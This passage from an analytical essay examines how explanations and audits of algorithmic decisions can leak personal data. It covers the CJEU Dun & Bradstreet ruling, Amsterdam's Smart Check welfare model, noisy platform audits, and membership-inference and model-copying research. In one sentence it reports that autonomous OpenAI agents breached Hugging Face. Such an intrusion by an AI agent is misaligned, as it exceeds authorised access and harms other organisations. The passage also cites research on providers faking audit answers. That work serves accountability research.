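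D&B must therefore describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The description must be concise and in plain language, and D&B cannot refuse to give one because the system is complex. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Someone scored by a model like Rotterdam's, which has 500 decision trees, could have the complete formula and still not know why her score was high.

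The judges suggested that it might be enough, for instance, to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In the example, the agency could tell the 42-year-old that she would have passed if she had been 50, but that living in the best neighbourhood would have brought her only to 27 points, too few to pass. She cannot change her age, but she can check whether the agency has her date of birth right, or object to how much weight it gives age.

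The expert's list fares unevenly under the ruling:

| What the expert wanted | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| The customer's own data | She is entitled to it, and to know which of it the agency used |
| The formula | Not enough by itself, and the agency does not necessarily have to disclose it in full |
| The value given to each factor | The national court decides whether she needs it |
| The intervals | The national court decides, though a counterfactual explanation reveals part of them |
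| Other people's scores | If the agency says they are protected, an authority or court decides how much she sees |

Under the ruling, if D&B produced a different assessment for the phone operator, CK is also entitled to see it and to have the difference explained.

I think this leaves customers in a weak position when an explanation is false. The CJEU requires companies to describe what they really did, but it gave customers no way to verify that a company has done so. CK had reason to doubt D&B only because her good score did not fit the refusal. If D&B had sent her a low score and a plausible but invented explanation, the letter would have given her no reason to doubt it.

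### Who weighs contested information

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, when disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a country to fix the result in advance with such a blanket exclusion. Authorities and courts have to weigh the rights and interests in each case. Protecting other people's rights may limit what a person sees, but should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all. Any limit must be necessary and proportionate, which depends on what the information is and who would see it.

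If a company believes that an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it has to give the contested information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU drew on an earlier ruling that allows a judge in a court case to examine protected data and release as much of it as the other side needs to defend their rights.

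This procedure could also provide the missing check on false explanations. Authorities already have the power to obtain any information they need from a company, and their staff are bound by professional secrecy. An official could apply the stated rule to a sample of real people and compare the results with their scores, without CK seeing anyone's data. But the CJEU instructed the authority or court to decide how much the customer may see, and did not expressly require it to test whether the explanation is true.

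The Vienna court, not the CJEU, has to settle the underlying dispute and decide what D&B must tell CK. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

### What the ruling leaves open about inference

The procedure for contested information applies when the explanation "contains" other people's data. An explanation that cites past borrowers clearly contains such data. A counterfactual explanation mentions only the customer, but in the home-loan test an adversary could use counterfactuals to identify some of the people in the training data. The ruling does not address whether an explanation "contains" a fact that someone could infer from it, or how reliable the inference would have to be.

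The company also has to raise the issue itself. If it does not realise that its explanations leak private data, it will send them without consulting anybody, much as Rotterdam sent its histograms. A company that wants to avoid explaining anything could also cite the research on membership inference and refer every request to the authority.

Judging each case separately works for a disclosure that is harmful on its own, such as the expert's list, but less well for leaks that build up over many explanations. Each explanation an authority examined, including CK's, might reveal almost nothing about anyone else, but an adversary who collected a thousand of them might be able to copy the classifier. A court deciding one customer's case would have no reason to consider the combined leak.

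The ruling also does little to protect a customer's own details if her letter reaches a landlord or a thief, even though the counterfactual explanations the judges suggested can be especially revealing.

### Changes under negotiation

The rights that CK relied on may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would let companies refuse, delay or charge for an access request on the ground that it was not exclusively about data protection.

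CK would probably have been safe from that objection, because she wanted the information in order to challenge an automated decision, which is a right under the GDPR, but workers in a dispute with an employer might not be. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposal to four past cases. In one, six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. An Amsterdam appeal court upheld their claims against Uber in 2023. According to the study, Uber could have resisted under the proposal by saying the drivers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute.

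The Commission also wants to make automated decisions easier to justify. Companies may make them when necessary for a contract, but at present they may have difficulty showing this if a human could decide equally well. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could decide would no longer count against them by itself. This could give people a right to an explanation of more decisions, even as the other change made explanations harder to get.

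National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have softened parts of the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal of proposed changes to the structure of the rules on automated decisions. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a later draft from June, would let a company refuse a request if it can demonstrate that the request is abusive, for example because someone makes it only to obtain compensation. The mandate still seems to include the easier test for automated decisions.

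EU governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they rejected a narrower definition of personal data, under which information that could identify someone would not always have counted as personal. Under that definition, a company could have argued that a list of scores without names was outside the GDPR.

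The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a committee draft from June that largely preserves the safeguards on access and automated decisions. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the governments can start. Until those negotiations finish, the version of the GDPR that the CJEU interpreted remains in force.

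### Whether secrecy is a pretext

D&B's conduct raises the suspicion that it used the trade secret to avoid scrutiny. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* that this is a general danger. In a principal-agent problem, an agent who is supposed to act for others serves their own interests instead. Cofone and Strandburg treat organisations that make automated decisions as, to varying degrees, agents of the public. Such an organisation may sincerely fear that others will copy or game its system, or it may be hiding an inaccurate or biased one, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

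They propose that overseers treat claims of secrecy as open to challenge, and look at the system's errors to decide when to demand more disclosure. Warning signs include a difference in accuracy between social groups and a large imbalance between the two kinds of error. For example, if 900 of 1,000 applicants for a phone contract would pay their bills, the score might lead the operator to refuse 180 of those 900 (20%) but accept only five of the 100 who would not pay (5%). The operator loses money on unpaid bills but does not bear the harm to reliable customers who go without a phone, so it has a reason to prefer this pattern.

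Under Cofone and Strandburg's approach, the imbalance would favour further disclosure unless the company could justify it. The disclosure need not be the same for everyone. For example, a company might publish its error rates but show its code only to a regulator.

The operator cannot observe the 20% directly, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have paid. It could estimate the figure from their payments to other companies, or by accepting a few low-scoring applicants at random. Error rates would also not have revealed the problem in CK's case, since an accurate score can come with a false explanation.

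D&B's behaviour is consistent with a pretext but does not prove one. The company may have calculated one score for CK and another for the operator and failed to notice the difference. An advantage of the CJEU's procedure is that nobody needs to establish the motive. An honest company loses little by showing the information to officials who must keep it secret, and a dishonest one can no longer count on keeping it hidden.

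The procedure does much less to reduce delay. When the CJEU ruled, CK still had no explanation, more than five years after an Austrian court had found in her favour. Few people would persist for so long over a €10 contract, so a company can benefit from even a weak claim of secrecy. This is a reason to require error figures from the start, as Cofone and Strandburg's approach would allow, instead of waiting for a customer to sue.

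Cofone and Strandburg write about trade secrets and gaming, but privacy claims need more care because they protect people outside the organisation. Whether a less revealing disclosure would have answered the same question is a better test than motive. Rotterdam, for example, could have withheld its fraud labels and still published error rates for large groups of the people it had investigated. By the same test, Meta has a weak case for withholding the ε behind its advertising figures, because publishing it would not weaken anyone's privacy protection.

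## Giving auditors access instead of publishing

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an official can examine contested records without the customer seeing them. An organisation can do something similar for a whole classifier by letting an outsider test it on real people's records and publishing only the results. Amsterdam agreed to this for a model meant to find welfare applications that needed investigation.

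### What Amsterdam released

In January 2023, Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the code, documents and data behind Smart Check, a classifier the city was still developing. The newsroom had fought for more than a year to get such material elsewhere, but Amsterdam handed over its material immediately. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, officials had worked hard to build a fair system and were confident they had succeeded.

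Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who first reviews each new application. It calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so that a reader can see which inputs raised or lowered a score.

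Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, explains that the city trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, which they used to see how it would score an invented applicant.

The GDPR prevented the city from sharing real applicants' records, so the reporters could see how the model worked but not whom it wrongly flagged.

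### Sending the tests to the records

The reporters therefore wrote their own tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real records and returned only totals. Lighthouse calls this a remote access regime and believes it was the first of its kind.

The totals were confusion matrices, which count the people the model flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, correctly left alone and missed. The city supplied them for eight characteristics: gender, being under 30, under 40 or under 50, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time or part-time parenthood. They covered the training and test data, a trial without consequences for applicants and a live pilot, using the model both before and after an attempt to remove bias.

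In Amsterdam, the reporters could calculate how often the model wrongly flagged each group, even though the fraud labels never left the city. This filled the main gap in the Rotterdam investigation, where the reporters had the rows of data but not the fraud labels, so they could not count wrongful flags.

Exact totals can still expose members of small groups, as in New York's hiring audits, and Lighthouse does not mention any added noise. Under remote access, however, an official can refuse to release figures for very small groups. Lighthouse does not report testing whether the model file itself revealed anything about the 3,400 past investigations.

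### What the tests found

Lighthouse's figures for the original model show why the full counts were useful:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a flag for someone who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

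Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city had chosen to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden the groups equally. If it had released only those shares, outsiders could not have calculated the other measures.

The city then reweighted the training data to reduce the bias against people with non-Western nationality. This nearly closed the gap on its chosen measure, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew. The gap between full-time parents and people without children also grew. A spokesperson later confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. The reporters found this problem because they could choose their own tests.

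In the live pilot in mid-2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than before and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing them. The city stopped the pilot in late November 2023.

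Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, or about 80 men and 98 women. A difference at least this large would arise about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

The labels are a deeper problem. The city admitted that its staff had to use subjective judgement to decide which applications deserved investigation. If they judged some groups more harshly, some wrongful flags would count as correct, and access to the records would not reveal the bias.

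### What the public could check

Without the journalists, the public would have had to rely on the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. In it, the city claims that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the pilot. The entry lists the model as "out of use", but still includes the favourable claims and omits the pilot's results.

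Lighthouse published its code and the city's totals, so anyone can recalculate its results or apply another measure of fairness to the same eight characteristics. But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women. The published tables divide applicants by only one characteristic at a time, so readers cannot use them to check whether this happened. To find out, the reporters would have needed the city to agree to run another test.

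Outsiders also cannot confirm that the totals are correct. Lighthouse acknowledges that the city could have supplied wrong or invented numbers, though it saw no sign of this and the results largely matched internal reports. It was more concerned that the city could not reproduce its split of the data into training and test sets. The figures for the reweighted model also differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, but the conclusions were much the same.

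### How much accuracy auditors lose

Zaccour and colleagues found that their simulated auditors coped well with noisy group counts. They also tested auditors who received individual records of poorer quality, using data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained a classifier on 70% of the people in each dataset, to predict reoffending in Georgia and public health insurance coverage in New York. They then gave the auditor some version of the remaining 30% and asked for the gap between racial groups.

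They repeated this with 100 random divisions of the data. The table shows how often the auditor's estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval computed from the complete records. The ranges cover both datasets, each with a small gap and a large one.

| What the auditor received | Estimates within the interval |
|---|---|
| Group counts for everyone, with noise at ε = 1 | 100% |
| A random 30% of the records | 64–72% |
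| All records, with the least important input missing | 12–93% |
| All records, with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95% |
| Synthetic records | 7% or less |

This test is strict, because an estimate outside the interval can still lead to the right conclusion. But small samples sometimes led to the wrong one. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, made the wrong group appear disadvantaged.

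An auditor who runs the model on records with missing inputs will usually underestimate a large gap between groups, and may not know that anything is missing. An organisation that removes columns to protect privacy can therefore make its classifier look fairer than it is.

Synthetic records did worst. One generator, PrivBayes, produced data that made treatment look equal whether or not it was. In the tests with a large gap, the researchers had created the gap by moving 95% of the people with a positive prediction into the disadvantaged group. A generator might do better with bias that affects many columns at once, but the results were almost as poor in the tests that kept people's real race.

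Lighthouse's synthetic data for Rotterdam had worked better, probably because most of those tests changed one characteristic and kept the rest of the record the same. Such a test does not require the synthetic men and women to differ in the same ways as real ones.

An auditor who has real records but cannot query the model can train a copy of it. This worked about as well in the simulations, but for the parole data it would have taken about 2.6 times as many records to get reliable results.

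Zaccour and colleagues did not simulate remote analysis. In principle it should be as accurate as having the records, since the code runs on all of them. In a summary for general readers, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) recommend remote analysis as a compromise between privacy and flexibility. They would make published group statistics a minimum requirement, in addition to auditors' access.

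Auditors may not need to see inside a model to measure its fairness. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained a program to estimate the fairness gaps of 1,650 small classifiers, using 4 to 100 queries for each. When the program was reasonably large, more queries reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is calculated from a classifier's outputs alone, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

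### A platform that answers with noise

In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann propose a more automatic arrangement for auditing social media companies' relevance scores, which predict how likely a user is to engage with a post or advert and help determine what the user sees. These scores can be sensitive. A high score for an advert about disability support, for example, suggests that the user is disabled or cares for someone who is.

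Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform favours men when it shows an engineering job. The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor recruits volunteers, asks for their sex and qualifications, and uploads the advert with separate lists of qualified men and qualified women.
2. The platform calculates every volunteer's relevance score, holding constant temporary factors such as the time of day.
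3. The platform counts how many people on each list received each score, adds Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε to every count, and returns the results.
4. The auditor compares the two sets of counts.

The auditor never sees anyone's score, and the platform does not have to ask its users about sex or race. But the platform can tell from the separate lists which group each volunteer belongs to, so the volunteers would have to accept that.

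The noise means that the auditor needs more volunteers. Let n be the number of qualified people needed in each group, α the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, A the number of groups, Y the number of possible scores and δ the accepted chance of error. The requirements are

without noise: n ≥ (2/α²) × ln(2AY/δ)

with noise: n ≥ (8/α²) × ln(3AY/δ)

For a tolerated gap of 0.2, two groups, 100 possible scores and a 5% chance of error, the auditor needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it, about 4.2 times as many.

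The factor of four arises because the proof allows half the permitted error for chance differences in who was sampled and half for the noise. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. The logarithms raise the factor slightly. The upper limit of 6.34 is 4 × ln 3 / ln 2, which applies only when AY/δ equals 1. No real audit comes near that, since even two groups, two possible scores and a 5% chance of error give a factor of 4.32.

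The factor of four is cautious, since it holds for any ε above half the tolerated gap, or 0.1 here. At ε = 1 the noise changes each count by only about one person, so reserving 15% of the permitted error for it would be enough, instead of half. That would reduce the requirement to about 650 people per group, or 1.4 times the number needed without noise. A stricter ε is still useful when an auditor tests many adverts on the same volunteers, since ten tests at an ε of just over 0.1 give a total ε of about 1.

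The extra volunteers are hardest to find when the group or the gap is small. By the same formulas, the auditor would need about 7,200 people per group without noise and 30,000 with it to check for a gap of 0.05. If only 450 qualified members of a minority volunteered, the noisy audit could rule out only gaps above about 0.41.

The example also compares the groups one score at a time, which is a flaw unrelated to privacy. If the women's scores were spread evenly from 1 to 50 and the men's from 51 to 100, the groups would differ by only two percentage points at any single score, and the platform would pass. The auditor should compare the share of each group above each score, as Imana and colleagues suggest for continuous scores. Adding up 50 noisy counts at ε = 1 gives a typical error of ten people, about half a percentage point in a group of 1,879, so the correction sacrifices little accuracy.

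### When the audited body sets the terms

Imana and colleagues assume that the platform will run its real algorithm and report the results truthfully, and they concede that this is a strong assumption. They argue that legal penalties and bad publicity would discourage cheating, and that platforms seemed to be opening up to researchers when they wrote in 2022. The last reason is much weaker now. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, points out that X, formerly Twitter, withdrew its free access for academic researchers in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later.

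A legal right to access is more secure but can be slow. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, May 2026) reported that researchers had filed almost 50 requests since October 2025 and that none had yet obtained access. The Act does not cover a city's welfare department.

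An organisation that allows an audit voluntarily can limit its scope. Goyal and colleagues give an example in which autonomous agents belonging to OpenAI breached Hugging Face, another AI company. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

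Voluntary audits probably also attract organisations that expect to do well, as Amsterdam did. Its model failed anyway, so a willing organisation can still get an unwelcome result. But we can learn little from these audits about organisations that refuse them.

An organisation that cooperates with an audit may still falsify its answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that a company could hide one percentage point of unfairness in a 400-query audit by changing two answers. They propose that the company answer a much larger set of queries without knowing which ones the auditor will use. It would then have to falsify many more answers, which would make it easier to catch.

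Access to the inside of the model also helps auditors detect false answers, although it added little when the task was measuring fairness. Goyal and colleagues simulated developers who answered a query with the model's response to a different one. They measured how often the auditor rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, which would be 50% by guessing. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 50% however many queries it made. Access to the underlying scores and internal calculations raised this to about 69% on average, which is still far from proof. Amsterdam's reporters had the model itself, so they could calculate scores independently, but they had to trust the city's data on applicants' records and outcomes.

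### Trusting the auditor

The public also has to trust the auditor, especially when the evidence stays secret. When DWP showed the IMA classified details of its advances classifier, the public received only the IMA's assurance that nationality was not a risk factor. Amsterdam's arrangement required less trust because Lighthouse published its code and the totals, so other people could check the analysis for mistakes.

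Auditors can also mishandle data. Lighthouse had to secure Rotterdam's records and decide when to delete them, but it never held Amsterdam's. Remote analysis also makes it easier to add a second auditor, because the city doesn't have to hand over another copy of the records. The second auditor could check the first one's work, although both would depend on the same officials to run the code.

### Explaining an applicant's own case

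A woman whom Smart Check wrongly flagged in the pilot would learn from the totals that women were more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. She would not learn why the model flagged her, or whether the city had incorrect data on her assets or addresses. The GDPR right to an explanation might not help her either, because the city does not regard the process as automated decision-making. According to the register, several employees examine a flagged application before one of them makes the final decision.

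The city could have explained her score fairly easily, since the model adds up separate contributions. But, as with Shapley values, the letter could reveal her details to anyone else who saw it. Auditors who see only totals cannot give her this explanation.

Some of the people affected objected to the model itself as well as its errors. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 it nevertheless asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that checking every applicant by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better access for auditors could not have resolved that objection, because it would apply even to a model that treated every group alike.

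## Which safeguard closes which leak

Amsterdam kept its applicants' records on its own computers, which prevented the kind of leak that had exposed Rotterdam's. The same measure would do nothing for Alice, whose neighbour needs only the lender's rule and the news of her refusal. The eight cases expose different people in different ways:

| Case | Release | People exposed | What the adversary had to know | Protection that works | What it leaves open |
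|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Charts with about 12,700 rows behind them, and the model file | People the city had investigated | A few facts, such as age, district and moving date | Putting only the bar heights in the file | Whatever the model file reveals |
| Lender's rule | Approval rates for high and low earners | Anyone the lender refuses | The refusal, and roughly how common low incomes are | Keeping refusals confidential | Outcomes that others can see or demand |
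| Influence reports | Average effect of each input | People in the dataset behind the averages | An earlier report, and who has joined since | Laplace noise, with one total ε for all reports | Accuracy for small groups, the training data, the explained person |
| Fairness figures | Gap between two groups, on request | People in the test set | Every decision, and who is in the test set | A test set the developers never see | Whether that set represents the real applicants |
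| Explanations and membership | Gradients, counterfactuals or past cases | People in the training data | The person's whole record | Differentially private training, without citing past cases | The explained person, and lost accuracy |
| Explanations and the explained person | Shapley values | The person who received the report | The report, and how the service explains other cases | Showing few inputs, restricting access, early deletion | Copies the person shares |
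| Dun & Bradstreet | Other customers' scores, which an expert wanted disclosed | Those customers | The formula, and roughly when someone applied | Examination by an authority or court | Leaks that build up over many letters |
| Amsterdam | Model and group totals | Applicants in small groups | Who belongs to a small group | Tests run by city staff, who can withhold small totals | Whether the totals are correct |

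Only Rotterdam's charts and the membership attacks mainly expose people in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues point out that most research on privacy in machine learning is about those people. Of the 25 studies they compare, 13 are about copying a classifier, nine are about membership, and only four are about recovering someone's personal details.

### Five routes to an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues argue that a safeguard can be judged only against the way the adversary gets the explanation, and they distinguish five routes.

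The simplest route for a leak is a report returned on request, where the adversary submits a record and the organisation sends back an explanation. The membership attacks mostly work this way, and a personal influence report or the letter CK asked for is also sent on request.

An adversary can also compute an explanation without the organisation's help, by studying the classifier's outputs or by building a similar classifier and explaining that. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, attackers reconstructed the missing explanations of an image classifier and used them to recover its input pictures more accurately. None of the eight cases depends on this method alone, but the consumer forum did something similar when it worked out the lender's real rule from members' outcomes.

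The third possibility is that another person's report leaks because she shares it or someone steals it. An adversary would obtain the Shapley values that reveal an applicant's income this way. In any such case, Oksuz and colleagues advise naming who asks for the report, whom it describes, and who attacks it. In CK's case the first two were the same person, but the list the expert wanted would have exposed other customers.

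Privileged access covers people who see more than the public does, such as Amsterdam's reporters or the regulator to whom DWP showed classified details. The fifth route is a published model or a simplified copy of one. Rotterdam's model file and the lender's rule both belong here, although with the rule the neighbour also needs to hear about the refusal. The rows behind Rotterdam's charts were not an explanation, but they resemble a published model because nobody could withdraw them after the release.

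Fairness figures don't fit neatly into either the privileged-access or the on-request category. The developers are insiders, as with privileged access, but they learn people's groups from answers to queries, as with a report returned on request. Unlike an ordinary customer, they submit a whole classifier, and the answer is computed from protected records that the classifier never used. Restricting access to the model would not help, since the developers built it. A query limit would not help either, because Hamman and colleagues showed that one query can reveal a chosen person's group. They add that the same problem can arise when an outside auditor holds the protected records and reports fairness results back to the developers.

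### Added risk

Before releasing an explanation, an organisation needs to know how much it adds to an attack. Oksuz and colleagues express this added risk as

added risk = success(predictions, explanation, K, Q) − success(predictions, K, Q)

Here K is everything the adversary already knows and Q is the number of queries. K, Q and the method of attack must be the same in both terms. Success can be any suitable measure, such as the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate or the accuracy of a copied classifier.

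Many published comparisons change several of these things at once. In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues report that their attack identified 5.0% of the training pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the best standard attack on the classifier's predictions identified 0.5%. They describe this as nearly a tenfold increase in leakage, but their attack also makes many more queries.

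A version of the attack without explanations hid groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture, rather than the parts that an explanation marked as important. It identified 3.9% of the training pictures, so the explanation added 1.1 percentage points and the better attack accounted for the rest.

The table compares the two versions on four sets of images, using Grad-CAM explanations. It includes the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that an attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack has 1.

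| Images | Members identified, with explanation | Without | AUC, with explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 categories | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.938 | 0.935 |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.722 | 0.683 |
| Larger collection, 10 categories | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.882 | 0.804 |
| Traffic signs | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.682 | 0.600 |

For the 100 categories, the explanation made almost no difference to the AUC, and the attack's balanced accuracy was slightly lower with it. For the larger collection, the explanation roughly quadrupled the share of members identified. No single figure for the risk of explanations would describe any of these sets well.

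Liu and colleagues also tried explanations from the adversary's own imitation of the classifier. With these, the attack on the 100 categories identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members, depending on the explanation method, which is no better than using no explanation. Oksuz and colleagues quote this range as the attack's representative result, but it applies to an adversary who never saw the organisation's explanations. With those explanations, the attack identified 4.3% to 5.2% of members.

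Some studies of copying better isolate the risk that explanations add. Oksuz and colleagues single out one in which researchers trained copies of image classifiers by the same method with and without explanations. Explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two easy image sets, and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones.

People in the training data can be at risk even when explanations add little to that risk. If an organisation stopped releasing explanations for the classifier with 100 categories, an adversary could still identify 3.9% of the members from its predictions. Most of the leak would remain, so the organisation should first reduce what the predictions reveal.

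### What differentially private training covers

Differentially private training usually caps each record's effect on every training step and adds noise. Patel and colleagues note that the privacy guarantee also covers any explanation computed only from the trained classifier.

The argument is short. Let M be the private training procedure and g be any calculation on the finished classifier, such as writing an applicant's letter. Take any set T of possible letters, and let S be the set of classifiers that would produce a letter in T. Getting a letter in T is then the same event as getting a classifier in S, so

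Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] = e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ T]

The letter therefore has the same ε as the classifier. This holds however much g produces, whether 10,000 letters or a complete published model. That is a large advantage over adding noise to each report, where the lender with 130,000 influence figures had to choose between useless figures and a weak guarantee.

The guarantee fails if g uses the training records again. An explanation that cites past borrowers does this openly, and a simplified copy does it if the organisation trains it on the original data as well as the classifier's answers. Shapley values often need reference records, and Patel and colleagues note that organisations commonly use the training data. Those records then need separate protection, and the two amounts of ε add up.

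Private training does not protect the explained person or Alice. It also does not protect the people in a fairness test set, whose group labels the classifier never saw. It would therefore have stopped the leak in only one of the eight cases, though it could also have limited what someone might learn from the model files in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. It does not stop anyone from copying the classifier.

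It also reduces accuracy. Patel and colleagues trained networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and to recognise facial expressions:

| Training | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| ε = 10 | 81% | 80% |
| ε = 2 | 74% | 62% |
| ε = 0.5 | 52% | 51% |

At ε = 0.5 the networks were hardly better than random guessing. At ε = 2 they lost ten points of accuracy on film reviews, and the guarantee still allows a true-positive rate of up to 7.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%, so it would not rule out an attack as successful as the one on home-loan data. Accuracy was close to normal only at ε = 10, where the formal limit is too loose to guarantee much. These networks learned from 35,000 reviews and about 8,500 faces, and an organisation with many more records would lose less accuracy.

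The explanations get worse too. For one face that every network wrongly labelled happy, the explanation at ε = 0.5 scattered importance randomly across the picture. With weaker privacy, the explanations began to highlight the area around the lips. *Analyzing the Interplay Between Privacy, Explainability, and Fairness in Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Ezzeddine, 2026) warns that strong privacy guarantees can obscure explanations and hinder fairness audits, so a private classifier may be harder to hold to account.

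Noise can stop known attacks even when the formula guarantees no meaningful protection. Liu and colleagues trained a network on the 100 categories with ε = 200,000, which is too large to rule out any leak. Their attack identified only 0.2% of members, down from 5.0%, probably because the noise kept the network from memorising individual pictures. The network's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, and its explanations were no more informative than a filter that highlights the edges in a picture without using the network. An organisation that reports such a result should describe it as a test against one attack, because readers who are told only that it used differential privacy will assume a guarantee that does not exist.

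### Protecting one output and leaving another

Private training is expensive, so organisations often try to protect the classifier's outputs instead. Masking hides or distorts the confidence scores that many classifiers return for each possible answer. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, describes versions that return only the three highest scores out of ten or add noise to all of them. Masking is easy to add because it works on a finished classifier, but the survey reports that attackers who see only the classifier's answer can still do well.

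Explanations give the adversary another source of information besides the scores. Liu and colleagues tested MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the scores, chosen to make an adversary's membership test no better than random guessing. With MemGuard in place, their attack on the 100 categories still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885, depending on which of four explanation methods it used, compared with about 0.94 without it. The share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell by about half, from 4.3–5.2% to 2.3–2.6%.

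Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining leak to the explanations, which MemGuard does not alter. That is plausible, but the comparison does not include the attack without explanations, so it does not measure how much risk they add when the scores are masked. The attack still queries the classifier repeatedly about altered pictures, and some of its success may come from the masked scores.

The reverse mistake is to protect the explanation and leave the scores exposed. The noise and caps that Ben Hmida and colleagues applied to explanations made their membership attack less successful, but would not stop an attack that uses only the scores. A defence against one attack may also fail against another. In a study that Oksuz and colleagues cite, small distortions of the explanations reduced the accuracy of a copied classifier by no more than 0.65 percentage points. Distorting counterfactual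 explanations with differential privacy worked better, and brought copying close to what an adversary could achieve without counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues recommend judging a release by the strongest attack on everything it contains.

### Query limits and access control

Limiting queries works best when an attack needs many of them. A compliance team that answers only 20 fairness queries prevents the developers from recovering everyone's race by compressed sensing. A debt charity could stop an employer from submitting dozens of slightly altered versions of one applicant's record.

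However, the more each answer reveals, the fewer queries an adversary needs. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment on a network that reads handwritten digits. A copy trained on the network's answers needed 1,000 queries to reach 95% accuracy, while a copy trained on gradient explanations needed ten. A limit of 100 queries per customer would have kept the first copy from reaching that accuracy, but not the second. For a linear classifier, a single gradient reveals every weight. An organisation should set the limit according to how much one answer reveals.

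Ten queries look like ordinary use, so software that watches for suspicious patterns may not notice them. An adversary who needs more can spread them over several accounts, though checking customers' identities makes this harder. Query limits do not affect an adversary who steals a finished report or downloads a published model.

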